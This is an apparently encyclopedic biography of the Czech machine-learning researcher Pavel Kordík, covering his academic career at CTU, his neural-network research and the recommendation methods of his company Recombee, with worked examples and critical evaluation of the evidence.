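# Pavel Kordík: from neural-network research at the Czech Technical University to Recombee

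## Studies, university posts and teaching

Pavel Kordík is a Czech machine-learning researcher and an associate professor at the Faculty of Information Technology of the Czech Technical University in Prague (FIT CTU, or FIT ČVUT in Czech). He is also chief executive and co-founder of Recombee, which sells recommendation software as an online service. His early research was mainly on neural networks, and most of his recent work is on recommender systems.

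A neural network is a model made of simple connected computing units, and training on examples sets the strength of each connection. The search function that finds dog pictures in a phone's photo album typically relies on one. To train it, developers run thousands of labelled pictures through the network. Whenever the output is wrong, the training procedure adjusts the connection strengths slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the network can also label pictures it was not trained on.

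A recommender system is software that ranks items, such as films, articles or products, for a particular user. In *Mathematics Behind Recommender Systems*, a talk to a mathematics seminar at Charles University in Prague, Kordík (2026) gave Amazon's "Customers also bought" as an example. If many shoppers who bought a tent also bought a sleeping mat, the software ranks the mat high for the next person with a tent in their basket. Each shopper has looked at only a small part of the catalogue, so the software has to estimate their interest in the rest.

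### From doctorate to docent

According to his website, Kordík completed a doctorate in artificial intelligence at CTU in 2007, focusing on the optimisation of neural networks and meta-learning, which uses experience from earlier learning tasks to choose or improve the way a model learns a new one. CTU opened FIT, its eighth faculty, on 1 July 2009, according to the faculty's annual report for 2018, *Výroční zpráva o činnosti ČVUT FIT za rok 2018* (2019), so his doctorate came from another part of the university. By 2012 he was supervising master's theses at FIT.

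He also coordinates the Computational Intelligence Research Group, which works on neural networks, optimisation and related methods. In *Recommender Systems*, Tomáš Řehořek, a member of the group who later co-founded Recombee, placed the group in FIT's Department of Theoretical Computer Science.

Kordík is currently a docent, the Czech academic rank below full professor, usually translated as associate professor. To earn the rank through habilitation, a candidate submits a thesis, gives a lecture and answers reviewers before the faculty's Scientific Council. Under CTU's rules, a habilitation board first weighs the reviewers' opinions, the candidate's teaching experience and a set of recommended criteria, then votes in secret on whether to support the application. The council votes next. The version of the rules that took effect on 1 September 2017, published in Czech by ČVUT (2020), requires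 a majority of all council members, including those absent, and the procedure stops if the candidate falls short. If the rector agrees with the council, he or she appoints the new docent from the first day of the following month; otherwise, the rector must send the case, with reasons, to the Scientific Council of the whole university.

Kordík's own habilitation took at least a year. On 20 June 2016 the council approved a five-member board for him and chose his lecture topic from three proposals. "Combining models" received ten votes, "Advances in artificial intelligence" two and "Optimisation of predictive models" none (FIT ČVUT, *Zápis ze 13. zasedání Vědecké rady Fakulty informačních technologií ČVUT v Praze*, 2016). At the same meeting Kordík needed exemptions to supervise two doctoral topics because he did not yet have the required rank. One topic was machine learning in route planning,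 and the other was recurrent neural networks, a type suited to sequences. The council granted both exemptions by eight votes to four. It passed the other five topics on the list, from three other supervisors, by twelve votes to nil, and recorded no reasons for the votes against Kordík's.

Kordík gave the lecture, "Model Ensembles", in English on 30 May 2017. He explained the basic theory of ensembles, which combine the predictions of several models into one, and then described work he had done with doctoral students since 2001, including ensembles of recommender systems. The minutes of that day, FIT ČVUT's *Zápis ze 14. zasedání Vědecké rady Fakulty informačních technologií ČVUT v Praze* (2017), record the reviewers' objections in some detail.

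Pavel Brázdil of the University of Porto called the thesis's seventh chapter "very sketchy" and thought Kordík should probably withdraw or rewrite it, because it had four pages of description and four pages of figures with little explanation. Brázdil also asked why reusing stored templates, which are recipes for assembling a model, should beat building new ones, and why Kordík had entered no competitions. Petr Berka saw the main contribution in the procedure for choosing algorithms automatically and in the use of genetic algorithms, which search for good solutions by repeatedly altering the best ones found so far, but he agreed that the text needed more work. Alexandros Kalousis, who joined over Skype, made the most serious criticisms. He said that the experiments used only a few datasets and were hard to reproduce, that the system needed a lot of computing power, and that the thesis left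 out details such as how long the search had run. Kordík answered that his code was public, that he had applied it to standard benchmarks, and that the method had recently compared well with the best available ones.

All three reviewers said they were satisfied with his answers. In the secret ballot, 11 of the council's 18 members voted for him and two against, and three ballots were invalid. His 11 votes were one more than the ten that make a majority of the whole council. The council was less united on him than on another applicant in the same field, whom it had approved by 12 votes to none in June 2016.

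The year in which Kordík became docent is less certain. His website gives 2018, but the council sent its proposal to the rector in mid-2017, and FIT ČVUT listed only one person, the professor Martin Holeňa, among the docents and professors appointed in 2018. These last two records would fit an appointment in the second half of 2017. Kordík had the title by the time the faculty drew up its list of officers for 2018.

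### The vice-dean's post

The record of Kordík's years in the faculty's leadership is also inconsistent. He lists himself as "Vice Dean for Development" from 2016 to 2024, but *Why you need predictive models and recommender systems?*, the programme entry for his 2013 talk at the WebExpo conference, already gives him that title. The faculty's own lists for later years give him a different one. In 2018 he was vice-dean for cooperation with industry, while Petra Pavlíčková was vice-dean for development. FIT ČVUT's annual report, *Výroční zpráva o činnosti ČVUT FIT za rok 2023* (2025), confirms that both still held those posts in 2023.

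He most likely held the development post first, later moved to the industry post, and kept the older title on his website. His description of the job supports this, since he says he worked on relations between the university and industry and introduced the partnership programme for companies. If so, he was a vice-dean for longer than the eight years he claims, perhaps with a gap.

In 2013 Kordík's list of current work included a new information system for the whole of CTU, a web portal through which students and companies could deal directly with each other, a start-up called Modgen and his habilitation. As vice-dean for industry he had his own department and a narrower brief. His main tool was a partner and sponsor programme, which gave companies some influence over what students specialised in and involved them in research with the faculty. The faculty also wanted more contract research,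 which companies order and pay for, and better conditions for licensing technology and founding spin-off firms. In 2018, for example, students in its Datalab laboratory helped to deliver a chatbot that assisted passengers on board Swiss trains, and studied video understanding for the streaming company Showmax. By 2023 the faculty had added a condition that it should consider a company's moral standing before entering into a relationship with it.

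### Courses and supervised theses

Kordík lists three courses at CTU. Advanced Data Mining covers recommender systems, search and some of the theory behind prediction. Its topics include how to estimate the confidence a model's output deserves, and the bias–variance decomposition, which splits a model's error into a part caused by the model being too simple and a part caused by its being too sensitive to the particular examples in the training data. Modern AI Architectures covers the design and optimisation of current systems and includes practical work. In the AI Research Seminar, students discuss recent papers and their methods.

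Recombee's *About us* gives other course names, Algorithms of Data Mining and Knowledge Engineering Methods. These are probably old, because the same biography credits Kordík with 16 years of experience in data mining, which would have been right around 2017 if counted from the start of his research in 2001. They also match his interests in 2013, when he was asked which achievement he valued most and put first the master's specialisation in Knowledge Engineering at FIT, which focused on business intelligence and data science.

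He has also taught outside the regular courses. In 2022 he gave a lecture at FIT to students of the prg.ai Minor programme. *When AI recommends what to buy*, an account of the lecture, covers a discussion about whether published research is useful in practice. The participants agreed that researchers need well-understood measures and a chance to test new models on real data.

The theses he has supervised range widely. FIT CTU's list goes back to 2012 and includes algorithms for folding origami, automated 3D printing and stock-market trading. Three examples give an idea of what the students do:

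- Jan Horák's bachelor's thesis (2018) tested whether a neural network can read lips, that is, identify words from video without sound. Horák measured its accuracy and built a web application so that people could try it.
- Tomáš Vopat (2019) looked for streaming accounts that several people share. A shared account mixes the tastes of a whole household and spoils the recommendations for each of them. Vopat's method picks out the activity of the other people so that the recommender system can ignore it.
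- Patrik Laurinc (2023) used large language models running on local computers to turn ordinary questions into database queries, so that a person can search a database without knowing its query language.

Many of the other theses were for the faculty itself. Students built a data warehouse for it (2012) and a dashboard of staff workloads (2015), and one wrote about strengthening the feedback from industry to the university (2014). Adam Jankovec's bachelor's thesis (2019) derived a set of skills for each student from course grades so that companies and teachers could search for candidates. These subjects are close to Kordík's work as vice-dean, and he seems to have used thesis projects to build or try out tools that the post required.

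Some theses led to joint publications. Čeněk Žid wrote his 2022 master's thesis on recommending jobs to students, and in 2023 he published a paper on the same subject with Kordík and Stanislav Kuznetsov, who had built the data warehouse. Tomáš Borovička wrote his 2012 thesis on constructing training sets. That same year, he, Kordík and two others wrote a chapter on selecting representative data. It is the most cited work in the selection on Kordík's website, with over 145 citations by Kordík's count.

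In *Student Research Opportunities*, Kordík offers two doctoral topics. One is recommender systems, including predicting shopping baskets and using long-term user satisfaction as a target. The other is the automatic design of neural networks small enough for devices with little memory or power, which is close to the subject of his own doctorate.

### Research Coach

Kordík created the Research Coach platform to teach master's students to write scientific papers. The student does the research and writes the text, and the AI criticizes it quickly enough for the student to revise and try again. Speed is a large part of the appeal, because a supervisor with many students can rarely comment on every draft within the day.

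This description comes from Ondřej Vaněk, who returned to CTU from business to become its Chief AI Officer and is responsible for the university's adoption of AI. In an interview that CTU (2026) published on 26 June, Vaněk called the platform a "great synergy between the teacher, the technology, and the student" and used it as an example of how teachers can change their assignments without waiting for the curriculum to be reaccredited. Vaněk contrasted it with bachelor's and master's theses full of "AI slop", incoherent machine-written text that other teachers at CTU did not know how to handle.

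This is thin evidence of results. Vaněk said that some of the students' papers are publishable at world-renowned conferences, which doesn't mean they were published, and gave no number of students, papers or acceptances. Vaněk also speaks for the university that employs Kordík, and promoting AI in teaching is part of the job. A useful test would compare these students' paper acceptance rate with that of earlier classes who had only human supervisors.

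FIT had for years used other means to steer students towards writing papers. In its summer research programme, each participant ran experiments with a mentor and drafted a paper in return for a stipend of 20,000 to 40,000 crowns. Fourteen bachelor's and master's students took part in 2018.

### Positions in 2026

Recombee listed Kordík as chief executive, co-founder and a member of its research team in October 2026. FIT CTU listed him as a docent in May 2026, and he gave both affiliations at the Charles University seminar in April. He no longer lists the vice-deanship among his posts.

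On his own website, Kordík describes himself as coordinator of the Computational Intelligence Research Group and a member of the Data Science Laboratory and RecombeeLab, which FIT CTU and Recombee run jointly. He also lists himself as a board member of prg.ai, a non-profit that promotes AI in Prague, and as principal investigator of three EU-funded projects. CapTTict, on technology transfer in farming and food in the Danube region, was due to end in June 2026. PoliRuralPLUS, on links between towns and the countryside, runs until December 2026, and FOCAL, a data platform for adapting to climate change, until November 2027.

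## Research on neural networks that choose their own structure

Before training a neural network, a researcher has to choose the number of units, the connections between them, the function each unit computes and the algorithm that sets the connection strengths. Good choices for one dataset can be poor for another. One simple unit may be enough to predict house prices that rise steadily with floor area, but it could not separate two classes of points that lie along intertwined spirals. Researchers usually tried several designs by hand and kept the one with the lowest error.

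Kordík's doctoral work at CTU's Faculty of Electrical Engineering automated much of this trial and error. His method, Group of Adaptive Models Evolution (GAME), builds a network one layer at a time and uses an evolutionary search to choose the units in each layer.

### How GAME builds a network

GAME extends the Group Method of Data Handling, which A. G. Ivakhnenko introduced in the 1960s. In the lecture slides *Artificial Neural Networks*, Drchal (2010), a member of Kordík's research group, explained the most common version of the older method. It starts with one unit for every pair of inputs, so ten inputs give 45 units. Each unit combines its two inputs, i and j, in a polynomial:

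y = ai² + bij + cj² + di + ej + f

The algorithm fits the six coefficients on training data, measures each unit's error on separate validation data and discards the worst units. The outputs of the remaining units become the inputs of the next layer, where the process repeats.

Kordík loosened several of these restrictions. Pilný (2015), in *Machine Learning-based Feature Ranking and Feature Selection*, a doctoral thesis that Kordík co-supervised, described the resulting procedure:

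1. The algorithm creates a random population of candidate units for the layer. A unit in the first layer has one input, a unit in the second can have up to two, and so on. Connections can skip layers.
2. A training method sets each candidate's coefficients. Candidates can compute different kinds of function, such as a straight line, a polynomial, a sine wave or an S-shaped (logistic) curve.
3. A genetic algorithm combines and alters the candidates over several rounds, favouring those with low error on the validation data.
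4. The best unit from each group of similar units enters the network, and the algorithm starts on the next layer.

The genetic algorithm needs a description of each unit that it can copy and change. In *Optimization of Models*, Kordík, Kovářík and Šnorek (2007) represented each unit's inputs as a string of ones and zeros. With seven inputs, 1001000 describes a unit that uses the first and the fourth. For some units, the string also encodes the form of the function.

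An ordinary genetic algorithm would soon fill the first layer with units that all use the most informative input, and the network would lose what the weaker inputs could add. GAME avoids this through niching, which keeps separate groups of units in the population. Each new unit competes with the parent it resembles more, judged by which inputs they use.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose a kiosk owner wants to predict ice-cream sales, and two candidate units both use only the temperature. One computes a straight line and the other an S-shaped curve that levels off on hot days. Their predictions for three validation days are:

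| Temperature | Actual sales | Straight-line unit | S-shaped unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 °C | 40 | 50 | 45 |
| 25 °C | 150 | 120 | 140 |
| 35 °C | 160 | 190 | 165 |
| Mean squared error | | 633 | 50 |

The S-shaped unit wins. A third unit, whose only input is whether it is a weekend, would survive even with an error of 2,000 because it belongs to a different niche. In the second layer, the algorithm can combine it with the temperature unit and may get a better prediction than either gives alone.

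Growth stops once the network is accurate enough. For the older method, Drchal plotted the error of the best unit in each layer against the number of layers and looked for the minimum.

In the slides *Algoritmus, co vyhrál milión $*, Kordík worked through a real example, predicting the median value of homes in districts of Boston. The best single unit shown used the local crime rate and had a validation error of 0.13, while one based on the age of the housing had 0.21. A second-layer polynomial that combined the two had an error of 0.10, and the finished network 0.08. The last figure probably understates the network's error on new data, because the search used the same validation data to choose its units. To measure the error more fairly, Kordík's design set aside a third portion of the data that was not used for training or selection.

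The search also gives a rough measure of which inputs matter. Units that use informative inputs multiply during the evolution, so counting the connections to each input ranks the inputs. Kordík had noticed this in his thesis, but the counts depended heavily on chance. Pilný made the ranking more stable by taking the median over several networks.

### Combining several networks

GAME normally produces several networks for the same task and uses them as an ensemble. According to Kordík's slides, the two simplest ways to combine models in general are to average their outputs if the answer is a number and to take a majority vote if it is a category. The models have to make different mistakes, because several identical models are no better than one.

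Kordík explained the benefit with the bias–variance decomposition, a topic of his data-mining course, plus a term for noise that no model can remove:

error = noise + bias² + variance

Averaging models trained on an unlimited number of independent training sets would remove the variance, which comes from sensitivity to the training examples, but leave the bias unchanged. Real projects have only one training set, so a common substitute is bagging, which trains a model on each of many random samples drawn from that set.

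Disagreement within an ensemble is also useful, because an input that gets very different outputs from the models is probably unlike anything in the training data. In *Ensemble Techniques for Credibility Estimation of GAME Models*, Kordík and Šnorek (2005) used ensembles to estimate when a model can be trusted.

Kordík's slides also list objections to combining models. A single well-chosen model is simpler, combining models often hides the faults of a poor training method, and an ensemble can do worse on new data than its members. He replied that ensembles usually improve results in practice, since finding the best single model takes a lot of tuning for each dataset. His main evidence was the Netflix Prize, a contest with a million-dollar award for better predictions of film ratings. One of the leading team's entries blended 107 sets of results.

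### Choosing the training method

Kordík and colleagues compared 14 methods for setting the coefficients of each unit in GAME. Gradient methods use the slope of the error to decide how to change the coefficients. Others imitate evolution, flocks of birds or ants laying scent trails, and most of these need many more steps than gradient methods.

The ranking of the methods changed with the data. On the Boston housing data, almost all the methods did equally well, and only two ant-based ones were clearly worse. On the intertwined spirals, ant-based methods were the most accurate. On data about a building's water and energy use, gradient methods did well and the ant and bird-flock methods did badly. Two versions of differential evolution, an evolutionary method, ended up at opposite ends of the ranking on the building data, so the quality of the programming may have mattered as much as the idea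 behind each method.

The researchers therefore let the search choose the training method as well. Each new unit received a method at random or inherited one from its parents, and units with an unsuitable method tended to die out. In tests on three datasets, with 30 networks for each setting, no level of inheritance was significantly better than the others, and the team settled on a 50% chance of a random method.

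Across all the datasets, this mixture ranked above each method used alone, but it was much slower than the best of them, the quasi-Newton method, which uses the slope of the error and an estimate of its curvature. The paper recommended using quasi-Newton alone unless computing time was unimportant, which weakens the practical case for the full search, at least with the computers of 2007.

In 2010 the journal Neural Networks published *Meta-learning approach to neural network optimization*, which Kordík wrote with Jan Koutník, Jan Drchal, Oleg Kovářík, Miroslav Čepek and Miroslav Šnorek. They tested GAME as a classifier on many benchmark datasets and again found that a combination of training algorithms did best on average over several real-world problems, though not necessarily on each one. They also concluded that ensembles and deliberate variety among the units helped.

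The title uses "meta-learning" a little loosely, because GAME starts from scratch on each dataset instead of using what it learned from earlier ones.

### From networks to reusable ensembles

Kordík's 2018 article with T. Frýda and J. Černý, *Discovering predictive ensembles for transfer learning and meta-learning*, comes closer to reusing such experience. The search now builds whole ensembles from simple models, called weak learners because each predicts only moderately well alone. The ensembles are hierarchical, so a member can be another ensemble. For example, an ensemble might average several groups of models, with the models in each group trained in sequence so that later ones concentrate on the earlier ones' mistakes.

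According to the abstract in the publication list of the Czech Technical University in Prague, the search runs on small samples of the data, which reduces the computation it needs. It produces a template that researchers can retrain on the full dataset or on another dataset of similar complexity. This partly answers Pavel Brázdil's question at the habilitation about the point of reusing templates, because the computationally demanding search runs only once and later users only have to train the template.

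The main result was that a simple ensemble of fast S-shaped regression models outperformed the best existing approaches on the Airline dataset, a large benchmark. Although the search was elaborate, the winning template was very simple. This is convenient for users but leaves open how much the more complicated hierarchies contribute. A 2017 conference paper and another 2018 paper report the Airline result in almost the same words, so the evidence is narrower than the number of publications suggests.

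### Estimating age from bones

The group found a practical use for these methods in forensic anthropology. The joint surfaces of the pelvis change as adults age, so experts can estimate a person's age at death from a skeleton. The estimate is difficult because the changes are gradual and differ between people.

Zdeněk Buk was the first author of a 2012 study of this problem in Forensic Science International, with Kordík, Brůžek, Schmitt and Šnorek as co-authors. They applied nature-inspired data-mining methods to pelvic bones from a multi-ethnic sample. The mix of populations matters because a rule that works for one group may give biased age estimates for another, and investigators often don't know where an unidentified person came from. In 2021, Buk, Kordík and four others studied the problem again using 3D scans of the pubic symphysis, the joint at the front of the pelvis.

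Pilný used GAME for a related task, estimating age from the mineralisation of teeth in X-ray images. GAME suited such tables of measurements well because the datasets were fairly small and it was useful to know which measurements mattered.

### After large networks became standard

GAME belongs to an earlier period of neural-network research. From about 2012, large networks trained by gradient descent, which adjusts all connection strengths together in small steps, became the dominant approach in image recognition, then in speech and text. Developers now usually start with a proven design, and often with a network that someone else has already trained. Evolving and training units one by one would be far too slow for a model with billions of connections. Automated search for network designs continued, but mostly with building blocks larger than single units.

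In *Dynamic Neural Diversification* (2021), Kovalenko, Kordík and Friedjungová argued that many simple tasks need only a small network, and that small networks learn poorly when their units duplicate each other. Kordík's earlier GAME method had used niching against much the same problem. The new method instead made the units differ more during ordinary training and gave them less similar starting values. These starting values raised test accuracy by about 40% in relative terms during the first five passes through the data, which shows faster early learning but not necessarily a better final network.

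In 2021, Chobola, Vašata and Kordík published their second-placed entry in the MetaDL Challenge, a contest in recognising new kinds of image from a few labelled examples.

Kordík and his colleagues also applied meta-learning to gradient descent. In a 2022 paper, Šimánek, Vašata and Kordík trained an optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's connection strengths, and found that it also worked on networks with a different structure. In *Enhancing Fractional Gradient Descent with Learned Optimizers* (2025), Sobotka, Šimánek and Kordík applied the idea to a less common form of gradient descent.

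Ordinary gradient descent uses the slope of the error at the current point. The fractional version also takes account of slopes on the way there from a chosen reference point. It has three settings: the fractional order α, a smoothing value β and the reference point c. On a quadratic problem, where the error surface is a smooth bowl, the step for each variable x follows

ordinary slope + γ · r · (x − c), where γ = β − (1 − α)/(2 − α)

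and r is the curvature in that direction. If γ is zero, the method is ordinary gradient descent. Good settings are hard to find, so the authors trained a small recurrent network to choose all three afresh at every step, separately for each variable.

They trained it on 2,000 runs of a least-squares problem with 100 variables, each run lasting 800 steps. They then tested it on problems with 30, 100 and 500 variables and averaged the results over 15 runs. At all three sizes it beat two versions of fractional descent whose α and β stayed fixed. The learned schedule raised α steeply at the start and lowered β, and it used very different reference points for different variables.

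The comparison is weaker than it sounds. For one of the two competing methods, the authors searched 147 combinations of settings and chose α = 0.6, β = 0.3 and c = 1. By the formula above, these give a γ of about 0.014, the closest to zero that their list of values allowed. The best fixed setting was therefore almost ordinary gradient descent, which suggests that fractional steps with constant settings helped little on this problem. The learned version can also vary c and γ freely for each variable, which allows nearly any correction, and its advantage may come more from that freedom than from fractional calculus.

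The researchers also trained neural networks to reproduce two mathematical curves and to recognise handwritten digits. On some tasks their method performed about as well as an optimiser that learns its steps without any built-in formula. They chose small problems partly because they had limited computing resources, so the results are limited evidence of how well the method would train large models. The optimiser must also be trained before use, and each step requires extra calculations to estimate curvature.

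*Applications of fractional calculus in learned optimization* (2024) used a learned optimiser to tune the fractional order before Sobotka and colleagues published their 2025 paper, which they believed was the first to combine learned optimisers with fractional calculus. The 2025 paper adds control of β and the reference point, and a schedule that other researchers can inspect.

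## Recombee: the company and its recommendation methods

Recombee runs its software on its own servers, so a web shop or streaming service can connect its site to them instead of building its own recommender. Several of the company's methods come from papers that Kordík wrote with students and colleagues.

### Founding and the earlier firm Modgen

Recombee was registered as a company on 16 December 2015, according to *Recombee, S.R.O. (Czech Republic)* (2026), a profile from the business-data vendor EMIS. In his 2026 seminar slides, Kordík wrote that he founded it "with my PhD students". That description fits co-founder Tomáš Řehořek, whose doctoral thesis, *Manipulace kapacitou doporučovacích modelů pro optimalizaci v Recall-Coverage rovině* (2019), lists Kordík as supervisor. It probably doesn't fit all the other co-founders, because Recombee says that only four of the six, including Kordík,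 have doctorates.

In October 2026, Recombee listed five co-founders besides Kordík, the chief executive. Řehořek was chief technology officer and Ondřej Fiedler was chief product officer. Gabriela Takáčová was head of business, Tomáš Bartoň ran the infrastructure and Antonín Král was responsible for data protection. On his website, Kordík describes his role as supporting Řehořek and the other co-founders, who built the company without outside investors.

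Modgen, the start-up that Kordík listed among his projects in 2013, was a forerunner of Recombee, at least in its technology. In slides from his time at Modgen, Řehořek presented "Recommendation as a cloud service" with three main families of algorithm. Nearest-neighbour methods look for similar users or items, association rules find items that people often choose together, and matrix factorisation describes each user and item by a short list of numbers. Recombee's early sales slides, *Recommendations Beyond Expectations*, offered the same kind of service with the same three families.

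Modgen also had other business and other leaders. In a 2015 conference programme, *Data revolution and Data as one of the natural resources*, its co-founder and chief executive, Jan Černý, presented it as a company for automated data mining in general. Černý did not co-found Recombee, and by 2017 he was speaking in *DataDriven* as the founder of another firm, DataBreakers. FIT CTU's *Bachelor theses* lists a 2016 thesis on the "Modgen Recommender System", supervised by Řehořek, so student work on the system continued after Recombee was registered. Most likely, the people working on recommendations left to start Recombee and took their ideas with them. It is unclear whether code, contracts or shares also moved.

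### What a client sends and receives

A client sends Recombee its catalogue and a continuous record of what its users do. When a page needs recommendations, the client's software requests a number of items for a particular user and gets back a ranked list. For example, a news site might report that reader 8412 has just opened an article about a football transfer and request five more articles to show below it.

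Drupal, a system for managing websites, has a ready-made module for Recombee. It reports what visitors view and shows them recommendations, whether or not they have logged in. Clients can also apply their own rules. Filtering removes items such as sold-out products, and boosting moves chosen items up the list.

The service has to answer quickly. In his Modgen slides, Řehořek described the challenge as building recommendations in 100 milliseconds from a database of a million users.

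The calculation usually starts with an interaction matrix, a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. In the simplest version, a 1 means that the user viewed, bought or liked the item. A 0 means only that no interaction was recorded, so the user may dislike the item or may never have seen it.

### Size and revenue

Kordík has published two figures for Recombee's annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of a company's current subscriptions. In October 2025 his website gave it as "approaching 10M EUR", and his slides of 1 April 2026 gave it as 6 million dollars. Even at one dollar to the euro, the later figure would be about 40% lower. He did not explain the difference or say what date each figure applies to.

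Counts of Recombee's clients also differ, partly because they measure different things. The April slides give "500+ customers" in more than 40 countries, while Recombee's website in October 2026 gave "10,000+ sites and apps". One customer can run many sites, so both can be right. *A 2025 Research Retrospective* (Alves, 2026) mentions "thousands of clients", but Kordík's *Modern Recommender Systems* mentions "hundreds of organizations" over the past decade. Recombee probably has hundreds of paying companies as clients, and the higher counts probably include separate sites or small accounts.

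According to Kordík's website, Recombee had more than 50 employees and hundreds of millions of active users in 2025, up from tens of millions of users in 2018. Its new clients that year included the British newspaper The Telegraph and the sports streaming company DAZN, according to Milarova's *Looking Back at 2025* (2026). All these figures come from people at Recombee.

### EASE and the problem of large catalogues

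By the late 2010s, much of the research on recommender systems used deep neural networks. In *Embarrassingly Shallow Autoencoders for Sparse Data* (2019), Harald Steck of Netflix showed that a far simpler model, EASE, could do better on most of the public datasets he tried. Kordík had no part in the paper, but Recombee's later methods build on it.

EASE is a linear autoencoder, a model that reconstructs a user's row of the interaction matrix by matrix multiplication alone and recommends the items it scores highest. It multiplies the row by a table of weights, W, which has a row and a column for every item. Training finds the W that minimises

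‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖², with zeros on the diagonal of W

Here X is the interaction matrix, the first term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets the penalty for large weights. The zeros on the diagonal prevent an item from predicting itself. Without them, the model could copy each row without learning which items go together.

This problem has an exact solution, so EASE needs no gradual training:

P = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, and Wᵢⱼ = −Pᵢⱼ / Pⱼⱼ for i ≠ j

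Each entry of XᵀX is the number of users who chose both items in a pair. Suppose a shop sells only tents and sleeping mats. Three customers bought a tent, and two of them also bought a mat. With λ = 1, the weight from tent to mat is 2 / (3 + 1) = 0.5, which is the score a mat gets for someone who has bought only a tent.

With more items, the matrix inverse accounts for all of them together. Suppose customers often buy both mats and tent pegs, but only because both go with tents. A method that uses the raw counts would treat mats and pegs as closely related, whereas EASE can give the pair a weight near zero after accounting for tents. Weights can also be negative, so choosing one item can lower the score of another. Steck found that allowing negative weights greatly improved accuracy.

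The difficulty is the size of W, which needs a trillion weights for a million items, or about 4 terabytes at 4 bytes each. The time needed to invert the matrix also grows roughly with the cube of the number of items. The largest catalogue in Steck's comparison with deep models had 41,140 songs, while some of Recombee's clients have hundreds of millions of items. EASE is still a reference point for smaller catalogues. *Alternatives to Shallow Autoencoders for Collaborative Filtering* (November 2026) sets out the formulas for EASE before covering other models.

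### ELSA

Vojtěch Vančura, Rodrigo Alves, Petr Kasalický and Kordík proposed a way around the size limit in *Scalable Linear Shallow Autoencoder for Collaborative Filtering* (2022). Their model, ELSA, gives each item an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it so that similar items get similar lists. The embeddings form the rows of a matrix A, and the model replaces the full table of weights with

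W = AAᵀ − I

ELSA scales every embedding to length 1, so the weight between two different items is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each item's weight with itself would also be 1, so ELSA subtracts the identity matrix I to make it 0, as EASE also requires.

If three items have embeddings (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), and a user has chosen only the first, the dot products of the first embedding with all three are 1, 0.8 and 0. ELSA then subtracts the user's own row, (1, 0, 0), which leaves scores of 0, 0.8 and 0, so it recommends the second item. If the user had also chosen the third, the second would score 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4.

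The computer never has to build the large table. In the code that Vančura, Alves and colleagues published, it first adds up the embeddings of the user's items, then compares the sum with every item's embedding. In *Making Linear Autoencoders Work for Large Scale Recommendation Systems*, Vančura (2022) gave 512 as a typical embedding length. At 4 bytes a number, the memory needed is:

| Items | EASE weights | ELSA embeddings |
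|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 GB | 0.02 GB |
| 100,000 | 40 GB | 0.2 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 4 TB | 2 GB |
| 10,000,000 | 400 TB | 20 GB |

Kordík's slides give 4 petabytes for EASE with ten million items. The correct figure at this precision is 400 terabytes, which is still impractical.

The tradeoff is that ELSA is less flexible than EASE. Its weights between two items are the same in both directions, while those of EASE can differ. This difference matters for products such as printers and cables, because someone who buys a printer may well need a cable, but someone who buys a cable rarely needs a printer.

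The 2022 evidence for ELSA is favourable but lacks detail. Vančura reported that ELSA was about as accurate as EASE on past data and consistently better in live tests, and suggested that its training procedure was more robust. The paper's abstract makes a weaker claim, describing ELSA's performance as "competitive". FIT CTU has since included ELSA in the 2025/26 lecture *Autoencoders for CF*.

### beeFormer and the cold start

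EASE and ELSA depend on recorded interactions, so neither can sensibly recommend an item that has none. This is known as the cold-start problem, and it also affects users with no recorded interactions. It matters in large catalogues because many items never receive a click.

A new item usually has a description, which a text model can turn into an embedding. Such models normally learn to put texts with similar meanings close together, but a shop also needs to link items that people buy together, such as a toy and its batteries, even when their descriptions are very different.

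Vančura, Kordík and Straka (2024), in *beeFormer*, trained a text model on user behaviour instead. Each training step works as follows:

1. The text model turns item descriptions into embeddings.
2. ELSA uses these embeddings to reconstruct the choices of a sample of users.
3. The procedure calculates how each embedding should change to reduce the error.
4. It passes these corrections back to the text model and adjusts its connection strengths.

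At each training step, beeFormer uses only the items that the sampled users chose, plus some random ones, because processing the whole catalogue would take too long. After training, the text model can produce an embedding for a new item from its description alone.

The researchers tested beeFormer on Goodbooks-10K, a dataset of book ratings, and measured Recall@20, roughly the share of a user's relevant items that appear in the top 20 recommendations. A beeFormer model trained on Amazon book data scored 0.2649, compared with 0.1146 for the best of three ordinary text models. Neither model had learned from Goodbooks users, so the comparison tested how well they transferred to a new dataset.

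Part of that gain may come from overlap, since many popular books are probably in both datasets. A model trained only on films, which avoids this problem, still reached 0.1782. In a separate cold-start test, the researchers withheld 2,000 books and trained the competing models on the rest of the Goodbooks data. The gap was then smaller, at 0.2710 against 0.2154. This test is more relevant to a shop that already has data on its older products.

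On Amazon books, where each user had chosen only a tiny part of the catalogue, beeFormer also scored higher than ELSA (0.0706 versus 0.0367). All these comparisons are with models available in 2024.

Vančura is the first author of the ELSA and beeFormer papers, and Kordík is a co-author of both. The two methods are also the main contributions of a doctoral thesis, *From Collaborative to Content-Based*, so a doctoral student did much of the work.

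### CompresSAE

Embeddings also take up a lot of memory. If a text model describes each item with 768 numbers, the embeddings for 100 million items take up 307 gigabytes. Kasalický, Spišák and colleagues (2025), in *The Future is Sparse*, reduced this to 26 gigabytes with a method called CompresSAE. Kordík is the last of the paper's six authors.

CompresSAE converts each embedding into a list with 4,096 positions and keeps only the 32 values furthest from zero. Storing those values and their positions takes 256 bytes per item instead of 3,072. During training, a second part of the model approximates the original embedding from the compressed version. Training minimises the difference in direction between the approximation and the original, because the recommender compares items by the angle between their embeddings.

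The team tested the result on live traffic, with about 8.5 million users for each version. They measured the click-through rate, the share of recommendations that users click, relative to an older text model called SBERT:

| Embeddings | Memory for 100 million items | Gain in click-through rate |
|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 204.8 GB | baseline |
| Newer model, uncompressed | 307.2 GB | 4.86% |
| Newer model, shortened to 64 numbers | 25.6 GB | 1.89% |
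| Newer model with CompresSAE | 25.6 GB | 3.44% |

These are relative gains. If users had clicked on 5% of SBERT's recommendations, the rate would have risen to about 5.24% with the full embeddings and 5.17% with CompresSAE. The compressed version kept about 70% of the improvement with a twelfth of the memory. These results are stronger evidence than a test on past data, although the dataset came from a single media client.

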